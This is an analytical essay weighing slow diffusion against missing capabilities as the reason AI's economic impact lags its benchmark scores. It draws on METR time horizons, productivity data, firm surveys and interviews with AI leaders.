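# Is the gap between AI benchmark scores and economic impact slow diffusion or missing capabilities?

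## How far does AI's economic impact lag behind its test scores?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare their systems mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A program or a human grader marks the system's attempt at each task, and the marks add up to a score that can be compared with another system's or a person's. Economists study AI's economic impact, which is its measured effect on output, productivity, employment, wages or business revenue. Statistical agencies estimate these quantities from surveys, tax records and price indexes, but their headline figures don't report AI's effect separately.

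By late 2026, AI benchmark scores have risen a long way, while the economic figures have moved much less. One explanation is slow diffusion, where diffusion means the spread of a technology into actual use, including the changes organisations make to benefit from it. Those changes require what economists call complementary investment, which is the spending on training, data, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. On this view, AI systems can already do a good deal of paid work, but employers have not yet reorganised to let them do it.

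The rival explanation is that current systems are missing capabilities that jobs require. The usual candidates are continual learning (improving lastingly at a task through experience and feedback after deployment, as an employee does), reliability (succeeding consistently when a task is repeated or slightly varied) and generalization (performing well on tasks that differ from those seen in training).

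Slow diffusion and missing capabilities would both keep AI's aggregate economic effect small for now, but they imply different patterns across firms and over time. If diffusion is the bottleneck, productivity should keep rising for years even if no laboratory releases a better model, and firms that have already reorganised should be pulling ahead of similar firms that have not. If capabilities are missing, even well-prepared employers should be gaining little, and more spending on staff training and software should not help much until a better system arrives, after which the gains could come fast.

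### Capability: time horizons and the Epoch index

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's capability by the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR calls this the time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and time them. They then run an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, six times on each task. They fit a curve to the results, roughly p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

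In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) estimated that the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That August, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its chart with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

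ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured 10 hours could be a little over 4, or 23. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. On 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but the growth since March 2025 has been above the 2-to-30-minute range.

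METR says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It measures a task's length by how long it takes people with as little context as a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and automatically scored, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks. Some of METR's newer tests try to cover this kind of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

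Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's position doesn't depend on one test that the best systems have nearly maxed out. The index ranks models, but its points don't convert to money or hours of work, so it doesn't show what a model is worth to a business.

Some commentators convert index scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these converted horizons with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is criticizing the extrapolation, and METR's direct measurements could still be accurate. But differences this large suggest that part of the gap between test scores and economic impact comes from how people interpret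 the scores.

### Impact: productivity and jobs

The broadest measure of impact is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. In US nonfarm business it rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported faster annualised growth of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures are volatile.

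Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, calculates that output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. It grew 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004, when computers and the internet were spreading. Li attributes 1.3 of the recent 2.5 percentage points to firms buying more equipment and using existing equipment more intensively. The growth that remains after accounting for these factors and for changes in workers' skills is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the usual proxy for better technology and methods. TFP grew 0.7% a year in the recent period, compared with 0.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 2% from 1996 to 2004.

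The most recent readings are weaker still. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, shows a fall of 0.42% over the four quarters to mid-2026. This is not good evidence that American technology got worse, because the quarterly readings behind that average run from +2.35% to −2.19%. That much noise could obscure a modest AI effect in either direction, but hardly a large one.

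In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster point out that labour productivity also pulled away from TFP in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom was clear in the data. Their statistical model put the odds that the US had entered a high-growth period by the end of 2025 at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. The 1990s precedent slightly supports the diffusion explanation, but we would also see heavy investment ahead of the gains at this stage if investors were wrong about AI.

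If AI were behind the productivity pickup, the industries that use it most should be leading, but the evidence for this is mixed. Li finds that professional services' contribution to national productivity growth rose more than other industries' did, while information, finance and education, which also use AI heavily, showed no such rise. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that productivity in information has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The two findings on information seem to conflict, though different baselines may explain part of the difference, since Li compares 2024–25 with 2006–19. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent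 pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI's spread.

Carollo and colleagues describe AI's labour-market effects so far as small and somewhat mixed. They see some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and they think most of the transition is still ahead. National figures show no large-scale displacement of workers. Li puts US unemployment at 4.1% in July 2026, close to where it had been since late 2024, although job growth had slowed to an average of 44,300 a month over the six months to July. Li interprets steady unemployment alongside slower job growth as a sign that labour demand and supply have slowed together, so weak job growth alone is not evidence that AI is replacing people.

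### Acemoglu's accounting

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, calculates that AI's saving to the whole economy is roughly the share of work affected times the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI cuts costs by 10% on tasks that make up 5% of all costs, total costs fall by 0.5%.

Acemoglu started with earlier research that estimated language models could speed up about 20% of tasks. He assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested that AI would cut labour costs by about 27%, which he converted to about 14.4% of total costs because those tasks also have non-labour costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The 2025 journal version kept that figure.

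Most of the forecast's inputs are now out of date. Researchers scored exposure with the chatbots of 2023 in mind, and the savings came from people using chat assistants, before agents could carry out long tasks themselves. The 23% came from a study of computer vision and depended on what systems then cost to build and run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Doubling both the exposed share and the share worth automating would quadruple the forecast, to about 2.6%. The calculation also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already speed up research and development, and gains from any resulting inventions would be additional.

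The formula is more durable than the estimate, and it shows why the dispute is hard to settle from national statistics. The "share of work affected" is the share of work that AI can feasibly do multiplied by the proportion of that work for which employers have adopted it. Two imaginary economies can illustrate the problem, both with the same 25% saving wherever AI is in use.

| | Feasible for AI | Adopted, as a share of feasible | Work affected | Fall in total costs | Fall in total costs at full adoption |
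| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy A | 40% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Economy B | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% | 1.25% |

An economist who saw only total costs could not tell economy A, which has a diffusion problem, from economy B, which lacks capabilities. A would eventually see a tenfold gain as adoption spread, even without better systems, while B has nearly used up what its systems can do and needs better ones. To learn which case describes the real economy, researchers have to measure feasibility or adoption separately, inside firms.

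### Two ways the gap itself may mislead

National accounts may miss some of what AI adds. In Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues make this case for one company, Nvidia, which designs AI chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them, and sells them abroad to firms that build servers. Suppose manufacturing a chip costs $10,000, the server maker pays Nvidia $40,000 for it, and an American data centre buys it inside a server for $50,000. The accounts add $50,000 of domestic investment and subtract $50,000 of imports. They should also add $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's design work, but no goods leave the country and no foreign buyer pays separately for the design, so nobody records an export.

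The Epoch researchers estimate that this understates recent US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and will understate it by almost two points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace. For comparison, growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.5%. Correcting the figures matters for measuring the size of the AI industry, but it does little to close the gap between scores and impact, because the missing income comes from selling chips. The correction would not change the measured output of an insurer whose staff get nothing extra done with AI.

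Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue more broadly in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that national accounts were never designed to track AI production. They put that production at about $250 billion in 2025, under 1% of US output, and estimate that it was growing at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. The growth rate mostly reflects that each dollar buys more computation and that the computation is used more efficiently. Customers may not value a thousandfold increase in effective computation a thousand times as much.

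The other difficulty is that an average benchmark score may misstate what a system is worth to a particular firm. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this problem. AI performance varies from task to task, and each organisation weights tasks differently from the benchmark. A firm therefore gets less from the system than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it needs most are those the system handles worst.

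Suppose a system fails on 2% of contract summaries and 30% of invoice reconciliations. On a benchmark made up of 80% summaries and 20% reconciliations, its failure rate is 7.6%. A law firm whose work is 95% summaries and 5% reconciliations would see failures on 3.4% of its tasks. An accounts office whose work is 20% summaries and 80% reconciliations would see failures on 24.4%, more than three times the benchmark rate. Gans argues that providers should report results by type of task so that each buyer can reweight them, and that firms may benefit from auditing their own mix of work before committing.

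The accounts office also shows why it is hard to separate feasible work from adopted work. If its manager tries the system and drops it because it cannot reconcile invoices, a survey will count the firm as not using AI. An analyst who has seen the 7.6% score could easily attribute that to slow diffusion, when the cause was a missing capability.

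## Why might capable AI take years to change the economy?

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, would rather judge AI by economic growth than by test scores. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella* that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%". He expected deployment to be hard because companies would have to change how they work, and he gave the example of forecasting at a multinational before personal computers. Offices faxed each other numbers, somebody turned the faxes into a memo, people added more figures, and a forecast emerged perhaps in time for the next quarter. The process changed when staff dropped the memo and began using spreadsheets and email to edit a shared file.

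In Patel's later interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (November 2025), Nadella said that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years of diffusion to produce growth, and that AI might take 20 or 25. A month later, in *Looking Ahead to 2026* on his blog sn scratchpad, he described a "model overhang", in which capability is outpacing people's ability to use it.

Nadella makes the most recent and most specific version of his argument in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (2026). He writes that models are "already plenty capable" for much everyday office work, and that a better model adds little for many well-defined company tasks. His example is a system that Unilever built with Microsoft to process trade claims. The team started with a leading model, built a benchmark, and collected claims data and records of the system's runs. They then tuned freely downloadable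 models until these roughly matched the leading model on that benchmark at a fraction of the cost.

The Unilever case illustrates complementary investment well, since the cheap system came only after a lot of preparation. But Nadella compares it with a more expensive AI system and doesn't say how much Unilever saved over its old way of handling claims. He also advises firms to optimise for reliability and send difficult cases to the strongest models, which suggests that capability still limits some of the work.

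### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI makes a similar argument in *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI, so they benefit if customers conclude that the way to close that gap is to use more of it.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing how many reasoning tokens ChatGPT users on the same paid plan use. Reasoning tokens are the units of text a model produces while working through a problem. A user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as many. This shows that people use ChatGPT very unevenly, but not how much value the median user is missing, since debugging software takes more reasoning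 than drafting emails. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* similarly objects that nobody can derive an effect on productivity from these usage figures.

OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit the tools would probably use them more and save more time anyway. Among active users of OpenAI's Enterprise plan, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. More than 80% had tried each feature, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole problem.

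Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, blames how people use the models. According to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he said employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or too big, such as billion-dollar problems. Giving AI only trivial tasks is a diffusion problem. But whether a task is too big depends on what the system can do, so giving AI tasks that are too big is partly a capability problem.

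OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models tripled in seven months. The researchers compared usage with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of self-contained professional tasks. Departments where a new model had improved more on GDPval tended to shift towards the strongest models faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). If users already had more capability than they could absorb, improvements should have made little difference to what they used. However, the correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation between departments, and with 19 of them, one at least this strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

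### AI as normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case for the diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform the economy. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades because a new capability has to pass through several stages that proceed at different speeds.

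Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or application, turns a method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion follows as organisations, norms and laws adjust. A review on the legal site Jotwell uses legal research as an example. Somebody creates a better language model, somebody else builds a research tool on it, and then law firms have to adopt the tool widely. This last step can be slow for reasons that have little to do with the model. For instance, a firm that bills by the hour has to decide what to charge when research that used to take ten hours takes one.

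Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages are slowest in safety-critical work. One of their examples is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own validation, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Hospitals have good reason to test such systems on their own patients before relying on them, and that takes time however quickly new models appear. But the sepsis tool failed because it was unreliable, so some of what looks like institutional caution is a response to the technology's shortcomings.

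*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields. Its main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay understates how transformative AI could be. Their latest restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), puts more weight on that potential. It expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expects the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than capabilities do. For example, AI may accelerate drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The paper adds that regulators might be able to speed up drug testing, perhaps with more of it done in simulation, so the length of the delay depends partly on policy.

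They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, so they don't attribute the whole lag to organisations. The forecast is also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve their own successors.

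### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

The usual precedent is factory electrification, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

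In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Those gains often required a new factory, so an owner whose old one was still serviceable had good reason to wait.

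Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

Neither delay is clear evidence of slow diffusion, because the technology also improved in the meantime. Electricity got cheaper, and a computer in 1996 could do far more than one in 1987. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003) provides more informative evidence from 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Measured over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as expected from their cost, but over five to seven years the contribution was up to five times as large. This is roughly what we should see if firms needed years of reorganisation to get the full benefit.

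Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalized this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Official statistics count the labour that goes into a firm's complementary investment but leave out much of the asset it creates. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first, and can rise above it later, when the uncounted asset starts to add to output.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who each produce $100,000 of output a year. In year 1, it moves ten of them off claims to redesign the process around an AI system. In year 2, five are still on the redesign, and the other 95 get 4% more done. By year 3, everyone is back on claims and gets 12% more done.

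| | Handlers on redesign | Measured output | Measured output per employee | Output if the redesign counts, at cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 | $10.00m | $100,000 | $10.00m |
| Year 1 | 10 | $9.00m | $90,000 | $10.00m |
| Year 2 | 5 | $9.88m | $98,800 | $10.38m |
| Year 3 | 0 | $11.20m | $112,000 | $11.20m |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1, although the staff are doing as much useful work as before. The insurer loses $1.12 million of output over two years and only makes it back near the end of the third. If the AI system had been no good at claims, year 1 would have looked exactly the same, but output would have recovered only to $10 million. The J-curve explains how a good investment can look bad for a while, but an early fall in measured productivity doesn't show that an investment is good.

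For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the missing assets would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. There is some early evidence of a J-curve for AI too. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers' productivity fell at first when they adopted AI, especially at older firms, and rose later. Their data run from 2017 to 2021, so they provide little evidence about language models.

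Some obstacles are beyond any one firm's control. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, points to government, health care and education, which make up a large part of the economy and are slow to reorganise. As AI makes other things cheaper, these sectors take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. In early 2025 he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, which would make an enormous difference over several decades.

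Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School, puts more of the blame on management. He argues in *Making AI Work* (2025) that employees who find good uses for AI often hide them because they fear punishment or layoffs. The time they save may then never increase the company's output. Mollick thinks firms need to make it safe to share these discoveries and set up an internal team to develop them.

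### What companies report

The best survey of executives is in *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, using samples designed to represent each country's firms. Around 70% of firms used AI, and younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. So about half of all firms, or more, used AI but reported no effect on at least one of the two.

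The survey is some evidence against any version of the diffusion explanation in which firms haven't tried AI, though executives' impressions are a crude measure and the survey predates the stronger models of 2026. But firms may not have used AI much. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them never used it. In a 40-hour week, doubling somebody's speed for those 1.5 hours would raise their output by less than 4%. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is about twice what Acemoglu forecast for a decade.

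PwC, the consulting and accounting firm, got similar answers from chief executives, 56% of whom said they were getting nothing out of AI (Angelo 2026, *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet*). PwC's chairman, Mohamed Kande, attributed this more to execution than to technology.

The famous claim that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by MIT's NANDA project, and is weak evidence. The researchers relied on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of about 300 public AI projects, none of which is a representative sample. The remaining 5% are organisations that got a custom or task-specific AI tool into successful production. Only 20% had piloted such a tool, so most of the other 95% never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded. The researchers also blamed the tools'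 inability to retain feedback, which is a lack of continual learning, although people often quote the 95% as proof of bad management.

Investors have looked for the gains in company results. In July 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, observed that the gains were showing up mainly at technology companies. Some of this may be profit from selling AI. According to Angelo, Nadella said it would be a telltale sign of a bubble if people talked only about the technology firms. But technology companies may also be gaining more from using AI. That would fit slow diffusion, because they have engineers who can rebuild a workflow quickly, and it would also fit missing capabilities, because they do a lot of programming, which current systems are unusually good at.

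When a firm adopts AI and sees no gains, the reason is just as ambiguous. The firm may be like the insurer in year 1, with its staff still redesigning the process. Or it may have bought a system that drafts letters well but makes so many mistakes on claims that somebody has to check every claim, so it saves no time. Executives at both firms would report in a survey that they use AI and see no effect on productivity.

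### Would human-level AI spread as slowly?

Patel thinks people use diffusion as an excuse for missing capabilities. In a December 2025 essay on AI progress, he pointed out that companies hire people all the time, and argued that a human-level AI would be easier to bring in than a person. It could read the company's messages and files within minutes and pick up skills from other copies of itself. Hiring is also risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a company that had vetted a model could start as many copies as it liked. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and Patel expects companies would be spending trillions on AI if it could replace them.

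He put the objection to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in an interview in February 2026. Amodei gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It is easy to set up, yet start-ups adopt products like it many months before large companies do. At a large company, legal, security and compliance staff have to review it, leaders who don't follow AI closely have to approve the spending, and the company then has to roll it out to thousands of developers. Amodei thinks AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did, though not infinitely fast, and he pointed to Anthropic's revenue as a sign of that speed.

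Patel's argument is convincing against the idea that AI can already do everything an employee does and firms are just slow to notice. A new hire fits into an existing job, so a full substitute for one would require little of the reorganisation that electric motors required. It might still face legal delays. Nadella argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that companies can't deploy such systems until a human accepts liability for them. Patel's argument also doesn't show that today's systems have little to offer. A system that does 60% of a claims handler's tasks very well but can't do the rest can't replace the handler. An insurer might still gain a lot from it by splitting up the job, though that would be slow.

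Start-ups and large companies can buy the same product, so Amodei's comparison is good evidence that procurement causes some of the delay, although a large company's old and tangled software may also be harder for an AI agent to work on. The delay he describes lasts months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, and it comes before a company starts using AI. Most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were already using it. Procurement doesn't explain why the systems those firms were using had done so little, though it may explain why they had not yet bought the newest ones.

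## Which abilities is AI said to lack?

Patel's objection to the diffusion explanation works only if he can say which abilities AI systems lack. His main answer is continual learning, which he arrived at by trying to automate parts of his podcast.

### Continual learning

In June 2025, Patel (2025) wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. By February 2026, he rated clip selection at perhaps 7. He still hired people for this work because human editors, unlike the model, improve with feedback over several months.

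A model does adapt within a session. Patel found that once he had rewritten a few paragraphs of a draft, the model began suggesting good ones. But its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, stay fixed while he uses it, so most of what it picked up is lost when the session ends. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job, such as video editing, as well as a person does.

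In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said training a model to do that would be easy. Patel replies that the laboratory would need one training run for its own way of preparing slides and another for the next small task, which wouldn't be worth the cost. A person can learn such tasks from a few corrections.

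Patel also cites how AI companies spend their money. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, and they buy practice environments for skills such as building financial models in Excel. If models were about to learn on the job, he argues, teaching them these skills in advance would be pointless. The purchases have continued, and *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes experts building environments for work as specific as cross-border leveraged buyouts and AI companies buying environments by the thousand. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company with millions of customers might sensibly teach Excel once even if every copy of its model could learn it.

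Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more radical criticism in a 2025 interview with Patel. He said language models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepts that the gaps are real but thinks imitation gives a model a useful starting point for learning from experience.

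Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its understanding of the world. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. Sutton's group showed in 2024 that these resets keep a network able to learn new things, but that is a different problem from remembering old ones.

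### Is a long memory enough?

Dario Amodei doubts that continual learning is necessary for most of AI's economic value. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, his February 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that broad training may be enough when combined with a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can consider at once. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and Amodei thinks a model with that much context can do a lot of what an employee learns to do on the job.

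Amodei also rejected the inference from training environments. The first GPT model, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalized poorly, and its successor did much better after training on a broad sample of the web. He expects the same from reinforcement learning. In his view, companies buy many environments to get skills that transfer, not to cover every skill.

Amodei's best evidence was programming, where he said Anthropic's customers rarely complain that its coding agent hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete written record of what a programmer needs to know, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding the point, because the model learned what it needed by reading the codebase.

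I think the disagreement is about how much of a job's knowledge is written down and how much could be. A video editor's past cuts and the comments on them could go into a context window, but a producer's unspoken reasons for liking a cut could not. Employers could record more of those reasons, which would be a complementary investment, so even this missing capability involves a diffusion problem.

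In June 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a model must store what it learns in its weights for the learning to last. One reason is that long contexts need a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, a freely downloadable model, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem.

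There is now some direct evidence on how well models learn from context. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems sequences of related problems. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and halfway through the tables change. The researchers compare each system's score when it keeps its history with its score when it starts every problem fresh:

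gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, achieved on average 25.4% of the improvement possible from experience. By this measure, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. None of the specialised memory tools beat the best system. Agents often stuck to mistaken early conclusions after feedback had shown that they were wrong.

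These results support Amodei's choice of mechanism more than his confidence in it. Keeping everything in context worked best, but it achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The sequences were also only tens of problems long, far short of an editor's six months.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of professional work, with 120 tasks that each consist of five linked assignments. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each assignment. The scoring is harsh, since a submission must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of the assignments and finish about 24% of the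 tasks. The scores therefore show that agents struggle to complete a long series of assignments, but they don't show that poor learning is the cause.

Most products companies have released store lessons outside the model. Claude Cowork and Codex, for example, save memories and reusable instructions that the model can read later. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel doubts that an AI could do a whole job this way, and compares the approach to a series of beginners learning the saxophone from each other's notes. The programming tool Cursor does update the weights of its autocomplete model from use, but it learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. No single employer could supply that much feedback on its own way of working.

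A newer research method, on-policy self-distillation, is meant to help models learn more from less data. One copy of a model has the full history of a work session in its context, and a second copy attempts the work without it. Training then adjusts the second copy until its word-by-word predictions resemble the first copy's, which stores the lessons in its weights. The method doesn't need a score for the finished work, but it can only pass on what the first copy learned from context.

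According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The October exam results and the products on the market suggest his prediction was too optimistic.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that continual learning was the main obstacle. In reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, he said that AI agents couldn't do most useful tasks for other reasons, such as confusion and poor execution. He also thought that models' weakness at learning was a matter of degree. They needed more examples than people did and were worse at judging their own work, but they were improving on both counts.

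### Generalization

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalize much worse than people. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he used this to explain the gap between test scores and usefulness. He said researchers want a new model to do well on evaluations at release, so they take inspiration from those evaluations when designing its training, perhaps without meaning to.

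Sutskever thinks models resemble a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best competitors. He expects a student who does well after only 100 hours of practice to have a better career.

His explanation needs both parts, because training towards a test would do little harm if the resulting skill carried over to other work, and weak generalization would matter less if the tests closely resembled jobs.

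François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If one system masters a game in ten rounds and another needs ten million, they may end up equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. It would also be far more useful to an employer who has only ten examples of a task.

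Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more efficient in this sense. He thinks AI companies have mostly broadened and improved the training data. This would explain why progress is fastest where a model can practise endlessly. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming problem on identical copies of the code, but they would be blocked if they all tried the same checkout on Amazon, and nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a company.

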